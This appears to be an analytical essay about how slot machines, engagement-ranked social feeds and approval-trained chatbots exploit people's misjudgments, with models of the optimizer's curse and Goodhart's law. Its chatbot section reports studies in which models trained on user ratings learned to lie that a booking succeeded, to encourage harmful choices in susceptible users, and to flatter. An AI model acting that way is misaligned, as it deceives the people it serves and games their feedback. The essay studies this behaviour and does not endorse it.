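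*The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) reports a series of preregistered online experiments with about 150 to 170 people in each. After near misses, people wanted to continue more, started the next spin sooner and bet more on it than after other losses. They also rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, which is the reverse of the 2009 result and contradicts the idea that near misses create wanting without liking. In a preregistered replication with scratch cards, summarised in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought.

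Near misses seem to affect how people play from one spin to the next. Nobody has shown convincingly that they lengthen a session, and they might shorten one, because a player with a fixed budget who bets faster and higher runs out of money sooner. The evidence also bears little on clustering itself, which puts the jackpot symbol just above or below the line. Palmer and colleagues and Pisklak and colleagues both used near misses with two matching symbols followed by a different one.

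### Time on device

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed designers, casino managers and gamblers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). She found that the industry judged machines partly by "time on device", or how long a player stays, and that designers adjusted the seating, the speed and the pattern of payouts to increase it. Loyalty cards helped them by recording people's play in detail.

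A casino earns more, on average, the longer a player keeps betting. Suppose a machine keeps 10% of every bet, and a player bets 20 cents every six seconds. She bets $120 an hour and loses $12 on average, and her third hour is worth as much to the casino as her first. But she can keep betting only while she has credits. If she brings $20 to a machine that pays out almost entirely in rare jackpots, she will usually be broke after 100 spins, or ten minutes. If the machine returns the same 90% in small, steady amounts, her $20 lasts about 1,000 spins, or an hour and forty minutes.

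Playing many lines produces this steady trickle. In Lobstermania, a one-line player waits about 20 spins for a celebration, and a 15-line player about three. Dixon and colleagues put the usual pace at one spin every three to six seconds, so the one-line player waits one to two minutes and the 15-line player 9 to 18 seconds. Designers understood the effect. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming told Schüll, "Positive reinforcement hides loss."

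Many of the heavy gamblers Schüll met said they no longer played to win but to stay in what they called the machine zone, where they stopped thinking about time, money and other people. Researchers now call this absorbed state "dark flow", and *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* considers it together with depression. Becoming completely absorbed in a machine may leave people worse off, and people who are already unhappy may look for something that absorbs them. Most of the evidence comes from players' own accounts, so it is hard to tell how much any one feature of the machines contributes.

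### Would knowing the odds help?

One way to sort these features is to imagine a player who has read and understood the PAR sheet. Weighted reels would no longer mislead her about the jackpot, and she could recognise a disguised loss by comparing the payout with her bet. The speed of the game, the small payouts and her absorption in play would not change.

In the 2013 sound experiment, 66 of the 91 players who stated a preference preferred the block with sound. Forty-two of them gave the sounds themselves as the reason, and enjoying a sound is not an error of judgment. Another five said they thought they had won more in that block, which was false because the researchers had made the winnings equal.

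Weighted reels have the strongest case for being called adversarial inputs, because the player holds a false belief about the odds, the design causes it, and Telnaes and the lawyer for IGT both described that misperception as a commercial advantage. It is much less certain how much extra gambling the belief causes. Near misses are harder to classify, since a player might know that they mean nothing and still press the button faster. Researchers could test this by teaching players how the reels work and then timing their next spins after a near miss.

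When a feature keeps informed players at the machine, whether staying is a mistake depends on the player's own considered judgment. If the player in her third hour wanted an evening without having to think, and considers $12 an hour a fair price for it, she has made no error that a better understanding of probability would correct. If she meant to leave after one hour and will wish tomorrow that she had, the machine has kept her there against her own judgment, even though she believes nothing false about it.

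The share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems gives some idea of how common the second case is, because the questionnaires that identify them ask whether they bet more than they can afford and feel guilty about gambling. In a *presentation to the 2010 NH Gambling Commission*, Harrigan (2010) put the share at 60% of slot revenue in Ontario. The same year, Australia's Productivity Commission estimated about 40% for gaming machines, within a range of 22 to 60%. These figures are rough. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (2024) notes that most studies of how gambling losses are distributed have relied on people's own reports of their spending. Heavy gamblers may not know or admit what they lose.

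If about half the money comes from people who regret spending it, a casino that keeps its highest-earning machines is largely selecting for whatever keeps those people playing. A fast game with frequent small payouts may be good value for people who leave when they planned to and still be an adversarial input to people who can't. Even a precise figure for their share of the money wouldn't show that a machine's design caused its players' problems, since people who gamble compulsively might do so on any machine available.

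## How feeds and chatbots learn what holds attention

A slot machine offers every player the same game until its manufacturer builds a new version, while a social media feed selects different posts for each person and revises the selection when she opens the app again. The company that runs the feed doesn't need to know why a post appeals to her, because a program can learn from her past behaviour what she is likely to do next.

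### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms tune their feeds to increase how long people stay, how often they come back and how much they engage (measured by behaviour such as clicks, comments and viewing time). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they do this because these figures represent the attention they can sell to advertisers.

X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to X, its program gathers candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. The program weights these probabilities, combines them into a score for each post, and ranks the posts by score. X (2026) kept this design in an update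 that May. The system shows the user the highest-scoring posts and records what she does with them, and those records help train later versions of the predictor.

In April 2023, Twitter was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Twitter had just published its formula, which multiplied the predicted probability of each kind of engagement by a weight and added up the results. No major social media platform had done so before, according to the Knight institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

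The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a program has to rank two posts and considers only likes and comments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with comments weighted 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.79 |

Post B ranks above post A once a comment counts for more than 1.5 likes. Post A might be a photo of a friend's new puppy, and post B might be a false claim about a local school that people feel they have to correct. Whoever chose the weight of 15 may only have wanted more conversation, but an angry correction adds as much to the score as a compliment. If post A then drops too far down the list for anyone to see, the system gets no more data on how people would respond to it.

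### What a long session means

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

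In their model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to an impulsive part of her, which they call system 1, and she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her reflective part, system 2, decides. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and after each item there is a probability *q* that her interest continues. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session and its expected value to system 2 are

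items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she sees while she is interested. The second covers the items she sees afterwards, when she gains nothing and still gives up *W* each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after "moreish", a British word for food that is hard to stop eating. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

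| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions grow from five items to eight in both the second and third rows, but the user is better off after the change in the second row and worse off after the change in the third. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If moreishness is the only thing it can change, it will maximise session length by raising moreishness to the level in the last row, where she gets nothing from her visits. Any further increase would make visiting worse than staying away, so the company would see her engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

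A change usually affects several things at once. A funnier video may be more enjoyable and also harder to stop after. If *v* in this example rises with moreishness, so that it equals 2 + *p*, the value to the user grows from 5 to about 6.5 as her sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. The value then falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero at about 14.5 items.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement leaves users close to the best result available when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. The second condition is needed because people can also stay longer for a sensible reason. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a series of ten videos because the platform didn't show her the one short video that would have been enough.

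The model assumes that a person's real preferences are those of system 2, which are close to her considered judgment. It also assumes that she correctly predicts what a visit will be worth on average, so in the model she never keeps using a platform that leaves her worse off overall. Someone who opens an app every night meaning to stay five minutes and stays for an hour may be worse off than the model allows.

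A platform could learn more by surveying its users. The user in the third row wants to see five items on average but sees eight, so a survey about unwanted time would reveal the moreishness that session length doesn't show. But platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, which Milli and colleagues note is partly why engagement remains the main target for ranking.

### Asking people about their feeds

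In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users in the United States install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

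A feed may be full of anger simply because its owner follows angry people. The comparison with recent tweets controlled for this, so any difference between the two sets came from the ranking, at least in the short run. The table expresses these differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| What participants reported | Engagement-ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
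| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Own anger after reading | +0.27 SD |
| Own happiness after reading | +0.12 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The ranked tweets left readers both happier and angrier. The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its rankings for whether people came back. Participants wanted the ranked tweets only very slightly more than the recent ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less, even though Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

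This is some of the best evidence that a ranking system can favour things people would rather not see, but the effect is modest and applies only to political tweets. The survey answers also may not be considered judgments. A participant might say no to a tweet because it upset her, and later be glad to know about the event it described. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall.

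Milli and colleagues then put together a hypothetical feed of the ten tweets each person had said she most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. About half the available tweets had been chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. But people may sincerely want a one-sided feed, in which case giving it to them will not make political discussion healthier.

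### Switching the ranking off and on

Experiments that change people's real feeds can show effects over weeks. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports experiments from the 2020 American election, in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

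Many people concluded from this that feeds have little political influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) questioned that conclusion by testing the effects of turning ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment turned ranking on for some of them.

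People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged than those who stayed, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't shift people's views back.

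One reason may be that the ranked feed had changed whom people followed. Participants who tried it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts' posts would also appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in unmeasured ways, and this could also explain why the two switches had different effects.

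The experiment shows that a platform can't treat a user's list of followed accounts as a record of what she wanted before the ranking influenced her. It does not show that anyone was misled. People often change their minds after reading new arguments, and the study did not measure whether participants approved of the change. It found no significant effect on their wellbeing, whichever way they switched.

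The effects on polarisation are less clear. Neither switch made Gauthier's participants feel significantly more hostile towards the other party. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which re-ranking X feeds by how much partisan hostility the posts expressed did affect how people felt about the other party. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased both polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. Ranking can evidently affect polarisation, but X's own ranking in 2023 may not have had a large effect over seven weeks.

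### What ranked feeds do for people

Someone who follows 500 accounts can't read everything they post, and the newest posts may not be the ones she cares about. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* acknowledges that predicting engagement helps people find relevant information, though critics also blame it for division and for people's attachment to their phones. For example, if someone always reads posts about bird migration, a feed can use the same method to show her a good one by a stranger.

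The experiments give this defence some support. Milli's participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, and the Facebook and Instagram users saw more untrustworthy content when the ranking was off. In Gauthier's data, entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one, which suits people who open the app to be entertained. But news organisations supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones, so the ranking doesn't suit people who use the app to follow the news.

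Platforms can also rank posts by criteria other than engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to label the values each post expresses, then reorders a user's X feed to favour the values they choose. The researchers tested whether people could tell the reordered feed from the ordinary one and concluded that the method worked. This makes it a practical alternative to ranking by engagement, but being able to recognise the feed doesn't show that people want it. The researchers also note that modern feeds use more than engagement, although X's relies on it heavily.

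### Chatbots trained on approval

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write something new for each user. Companies usually train chatbots partly on ratings from paid reviewers, and some have begun to use ratings from customers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a response. Customer ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the product is meant to please.

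In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this kind of training might produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they adjusted the model to make responses like those that got a thumbs-up more likely and responses like those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

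In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. Nobody had instructed it to lie, but its responses varied at random, and the false ones got better ratings.

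The user's mistake here is easy to identify, because she believes she has a ticket and doesn't. Her rating is wrong by her own standards, and training selected the response because of that mistake. The false confirmation is therefore an adversarial input, even though the model has no theory of human gullibility and the researchers asked only for good ratings.

In another scenario, simulated users told the chatbot about their problems and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic, since many people would prefer honest advice, so they repeated the training with only a small share of users who approved. Even when the share was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

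Suppose 20 users in 1,000 reward encouragement and the other 980 reward caution. A chatbot that always urges caution gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that always encourages gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly gets 1,000. The ratings therefore reward it for identifying susceptible users. In the main experiment, the description of these users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers removed this hint but left other differences between the groups.

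Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie about reservations, but it instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the mix. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

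The main weakness of these experiments is that they involved no real people. The researchers decided that some users would reward harmful responses, so the results can't show how many real users would. The experiments do show that if such users exist, and the model can recognise them, fairly simple training can find them. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

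Williams and colleagues cite some similar evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues, training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

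An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

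OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

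OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

As in the simulations, training on approval seems to have contributed to a result nobody had asked for. But this is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes. There was no sign that the model targeted particular people. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update, so what people reported after release may have helped correct the problem.

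A short test may favour flattery because people respond well to it at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports controlled experiments comparing responses to flattering and less flattering answers about personal conflicts. In one experiment, people who got a flattering answer rated themselves about 2.1 points more in the right on the study's scale and were about 1.4 points less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the answer's quality about 0.6 points higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again about 0.8 points higher.

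Some of these effects were less robust than others. When the chatbot had a more humanlike manner, flattery increased people's intention to return by only about 0.2 points. In another of the paper's experiments, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by about 1.0 point and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by about 0.5. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they later did.

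Some people in a quarrel are in the right, so flattering them isn't always a mistake. But the chatbot people happened to get changed their opinion of themselves without changing whether they were in the right. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would have picked the flattering one. To the extent that people rated it highly because it inflated their view of their own case, the company would have been selecting for misjudgment.

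### Learning from behaviour the system has influenced

Inferring what people value from their behaviour is hard, and feeds and chatbots also influence the behaviour they learn from. Dezfouli's adversary got players to favour one of two squares that gave equal rewards. A system learning only from their choices would have inferred that they preferred that square.

The same thing can happen without an adversary. Suppose someone watches a video of a car crash because it is at the top of her feed. The system predicts that she will watch another and shows her three, and she watches two of them. Her record now shows an interest in car crashes. She may be fascinated by them, or she may watch whatever she is shown when she's tired. Showing her other things at the same hour or asking her the next morning could reveal which is true, but a system designed only to maximise tonight's viewing time doesn't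 need that information.

This doesn't make a whole feed an adversarial input. Most feeds work more like the baker who kept his customers' favourite recipe, except that a feed chooses different posts for each person, and some of those posts are bad for the people who see them. The puppy photograph and the post about bird migration may reach the top because people judge them correctly. The term "adversarial input" better fits political posts that people reply to but would rather not have seen, although Milli's results suggest that the average difference is small. It fits best when a chatbot gets a good rating for telling someone something false.

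The company does not have to intend any harm in these cases. The company in Kleinberg's model wants its users to be happy, and OpenAI thought it was improving its product. Searching for what holds attention takes little extra effort, because every refresh of a feed and every rated answer is another trial. The search can also adapt to one person's weaknesses without anyone at the company knowing what they are.

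That makes some failures hard to detect. OpenAI's update changed the chatbot's manner for a great many people, and the company saw the problem within days. If an update instead encouraged 2% of users to make harmful choices, and those users gave it a thumbs-up, its average rating would rise. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They suggest that someone would have to examine responses to the kinds of conversations the model was trained on to catch the behaviour, and usually only the company that trained it can do that.

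## What changes when someone else does the searching

A person who picks the most appealing of three plans for Saturday tends to overrate the one she picks, even if nobody has tried to influence her. Some of the error in choosing a slot machine or a bag of cheese puffs arises the same way. We need to know how large this ordinary error is to find out how much more error someone else's search adds.

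### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if her estimates are right on average. A project can rank first because it is good or because she overestimated it, and usually it does so for both reasons.

In their simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so she gets, on average, 0.85 less than she expected. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for longer lists, which are 1.03 for four projects and 1.54 for ten. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment is about 2 for 30 options. For 1,000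 it is 3.24, so it keeps growing, but more slowly as the list gets longer.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers projects of unequal value. It compares the project the chooser picks with the one that is truly best. The pick has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its error (the estimate minus the true value) is at least as large. The error for the truly best project averages zero, because its estimate played no part in singling it out. The error for the pick must therefore average zero or more.

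The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the slot player wakes up in a good mood and overrates her sister's company, the cinema and the casino by the same amount, she still ranks them in the same order. Her estimates of plans she weighs on the same morning probably share many errors, so the curse should affect her less than these figures suggest.

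Disappointment doesn't prove that the curse caused it, since people can also be too optimistic about every option they consider. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2021) separates this systematic bias from the bias that selection produces.

### The same ratings, searched for different purposes

A simple model illustrates what happens when someone else does the choosing. In it, a person's rating of a plan equals the plan's value to her, by her considered judgment, plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

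If she thinks of three plans and takes the one she rates highest, its rating averages 1.20. This is higher than 0.85 because ratings now vary with value as well as error, so their standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winning rating, and the plan she picks is worth 0.60.

A supplier can instead choose from 1,000 designs. Higher ratings let it charge more, but real value costs money to provide. If a point of value costs as much as a point of rating brings in, profit is rating minus value, which is her error. The supplier therefore picks the design she overrates most. On average, that design has a rating of 3.24 and a value of 0, the same value as a design chosen at random.

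| Options compared | Chosen for the highest | Average rating | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of her own plans | Rating | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 designs | Rating | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 designs | Rating minus half the value | 4.35 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 designs | Rating minus value | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000 designs | Rating minus 1.5 times the value | 1.45 | −1.45 |

The second row describes an honest search, such as the baker's when he keeps the recipe his customers like best. He doesn't deliberately overstate anything, and his customers get nearly four times as much value as the person who chose among three plans of her own. They also overrate his bread by 2.29, more than she overrates her plan. A large search by someone else can therefore produce both a bigger misjudgment and a better result. The design in the last row is harmful, yet it has a higher average rating than the best of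 her three plans.

Smith and Winkler propose "disciplined skepticism" as a remedy for the curse. Before choosing, the decision maker uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what she already believed about options of that kind, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. In the model, this means halving every rating, which makes her expectations accurate without changing which plan comes first. When some ratings are less reliable than others, the correction can change her choice. Suppose she rates a familiar restaurant 1.0 and a new one 2.0, and the errors in those ratings have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Under Bayes' rule, the first rating is multiplied by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, so the familiar restaurant now rates higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.4.

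The remedy requires her to know how values and errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge would come from. She might learn it from experience with her own plans, but what she learned would mislead her about the supplier's design. Halving the design's estimated value of 3.24 gives 1.62, which is still more than the 0.60 she expects from her own best plan, although the design is worth 0 on average. To correct for this supplier, she would have to subtract about 3.24 instead of halving, and she could know that only if she knew how the supplier chose the design.

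### Goodhart effects with and without an adversary

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This causes the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it.

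Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options outside the range in which the measure worked, as when a gull meets a giant egg. Causal Goodhart results from the chooser's own intervention. For example, a teacher who changes the grades raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals.

A shelf with four designs can illustrate Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the adversarial form. All four are worth the same to a buyer, but she overrates two of them by 1 and underrates the other two by 1. In each pair, the supplier makes a profit of 1 on one design and a loss of 1 on the other. With all four on the shelf, she takes one of the two she overrates, and the supplier is as likely to lose as to gain.

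The supplier now multiplies each design's profit by the buyer's error and stocks only the designs with a positive result. That leaves the profitable design she overrates and the unprofitable one she underrates, and she takes the profitable one every time. Profit and error were unrelated across the four designs, but the supplier made them correlated by choosing what to stock. The buyer still chooses freely by her own ratings, but applying them more carefully won't help her. She loses nothing here because the designs are equally valuable, but she would lose if the profitable design were worse.

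Buyers can also give a supplier a reason to exploit their errors. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story they treat as doubtful, in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, someone who always buys the best-tasting crisps pays suppliers for anything that improves the taste, whether or not it makes the crisps better for her.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a trained model that actively manipulates the measure used to score it. The paper treats this as unlikely in the models tested, because they were not capable enough. This narrower usage would leave out cuckoo chicks, whose calls exploit reed warblers without any planning.

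### When very large errors are not rare enough

In the model with normally distributed errors, a larger honest search always helps the person more, though she also overrates the result more. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare, so that an error above 9, for example, would practically never occur.

Suppose instead that the chance of overrating a plan by more than *x* is 1/(1 + *x*)², while values still follow the bell curve. One plan in a hundred then has an error above 9, and one in ten thousand has an error above 99. The better-rated of two such plans is worth about 0.43 on average. The best-rated of 1,000 is worth less than 0.1, so the person would have done better to stop at two. Its rating is typically about 37, and its value hardly affects its rank because differences in value are too small to make up for an error of that size.

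Errors of this kind are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results about someone who accepts only options rated above a threshold and keeps raising it. If errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of what she accepts approaches the average of all the options, so her selectiveness gains her nothing. If errors are still independent but have sufficiently light tails, and value has no upper limit, the average value of what she accepts grows without limit.

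In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version holds. The search of 1,000 plans illustrates the weak version, since it leaves the person about where a random choice would. She would end up worse off than that only if her errors were larger for worse plans. Kwa and colleagues say that errors and values do not seem to be independent in practice. For instance, a food that people finish without noticing may also be bad for them in large amounts.

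Kwa and colleagues also tested two programs that score text from chatbots. One program's scores for text written by a language model were close to a normal distribution. Even a search for the highest-scoring text reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. This suggests that the programs' errors have light tails. We can't infer the same about people, whose errors come from a different source, and whether their errors have light tails greatly affects how much searching others can safely do on their behalf.

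### Taking the top plan and sampling plausible ones

Nobody planning a Saturday lists every possible way to spend it. Most plans never occur to her, and she doesn't always choose the best of those that do. A simple formula represents both facts. Let *p* be the probability that a plan comes to mind, *U* her rating of it, and *β* the strength with which ratings influence her. The probability *q* that she chooses the plan is

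*q* ∝ *p* · exp(*βU*),

where the sign ∝ means that she divides by the total over all plans so that the probabilities add up to 1. If *β* is 0, she does whatever comes to mind. As *β* grows, she comes closer to always taking the top-rated plan.

When every plan is equally likely to come to mind, the formula reduces to a rule called softmax. *We can do better than argmax* recommends this rule because it gives every option a probability instead of naming one winner. *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions* explains that softmax is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each score and then taking the highest. With *p* included, the score is *βU* plus the natural logarithm of *p*, so a plan that rarely comes to mind starts with a handicap. The same formula solves the training problem that Kwa and colleagues study, in which a program seeks a high average rating but pays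 a penalty for departing from its usual behaviour. (Their *β* measures the penalty and is the inverse of this one.)

Suppose she rates an ordinary plan 1, and a misleading plan has a one-in-a-million chance of coming to mind. With *β* = 1, the misleading plan's handicap is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 points. She chooses it only 0.8% of the time if she rates it 10, but 99.4% of the time if she rates it 20. Someone who compared every plan and took the highest-rated one would choose it at a rating of 1.01.

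Sampling therefore protects her against moderate errors in her ratings, but not against enormous ones. The protection also weakens as ratings influence her more. With *β* = 2, the handicap is only 6.9 points, and she chooses the plan rated 10 about 98.5% of the time. The protection fails completely against heavy-tailed errors. With these, one plan in a million has an error above 999, compared with about 4.8, well within the handicap, for normal errors of the size used earlier.

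The formula is a model, not a finding about how people plan. In the model, the misleading plan has a handicap only because it seldom comes to mind, and an outsider can change that by putting the plan in front of her with an advertisement or a notification. The table shows how often she chooses the misleading plan, with *β* = 1, when it is as likely to come to mind as the ordinary plan.

| Her rating of the misleading plan | Comes to mind one time in a million | An outsider presents it |
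| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0003% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

An outsider can show a person an option she would never have thought of. Once she is looking at it, even a modest error in her judgment can lead her to choose it, so the outsider doesn't need to find an option she misjudges enormously. But considering only the options she thinks of herself also keeps her from finding good plans. A friend who recommends an unfamiliar album or a doctor who suggests an unfamiliar treatment adds to those options, and she is often better off for it.

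### Four tests

Based on the two models, four things seem worth checking before treating a product as an adversarial input. Together they indicate how likely a search is to find and use a person's misjudgments. Showing that she has misjudged the product requires separate evidence.

It matters who generates the options, because an outsider can compare thousands and present one that the person choosing would never have thought of. That alone is no reason for suspicion, since a baker does the same.

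The baker and the supplier who picks whatever people overrate most are rewarded for different things. One test is whether the generator would gain or lose if its customers judged the product correctly. A baker with good bread has little to fear from better-informed customers, but a casino that relies on players misreading its reels would presumably earn less from players who understood them. The reward needn't be money, since a chatbot's training signal and a cuckoo's extra meals have the same effect.

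A supplier's ability to find a person's errors depends on how much feedback it gets. In the first model, the supplier knew exactly how much the person overrated each design. A real supplier has to guess. If its guesses have a correlation of *r* with her true errors, the design it picks has an average error of *r* × 3.24. With a correlation of 0.3, the average error is 0.97. The design's value still averages 0, so its average rating is also 0.97, which is below the 1.20 of her own best plan. With a correlation of 0.9, the average error is 2.92. Increasing the number of designs helps the supplier much less. With a million designs and a correlation of 0.3, the average error is only about 1.5. A supplier that can measure people's responses accurately is therefore more dangerous than one that just has many designs.

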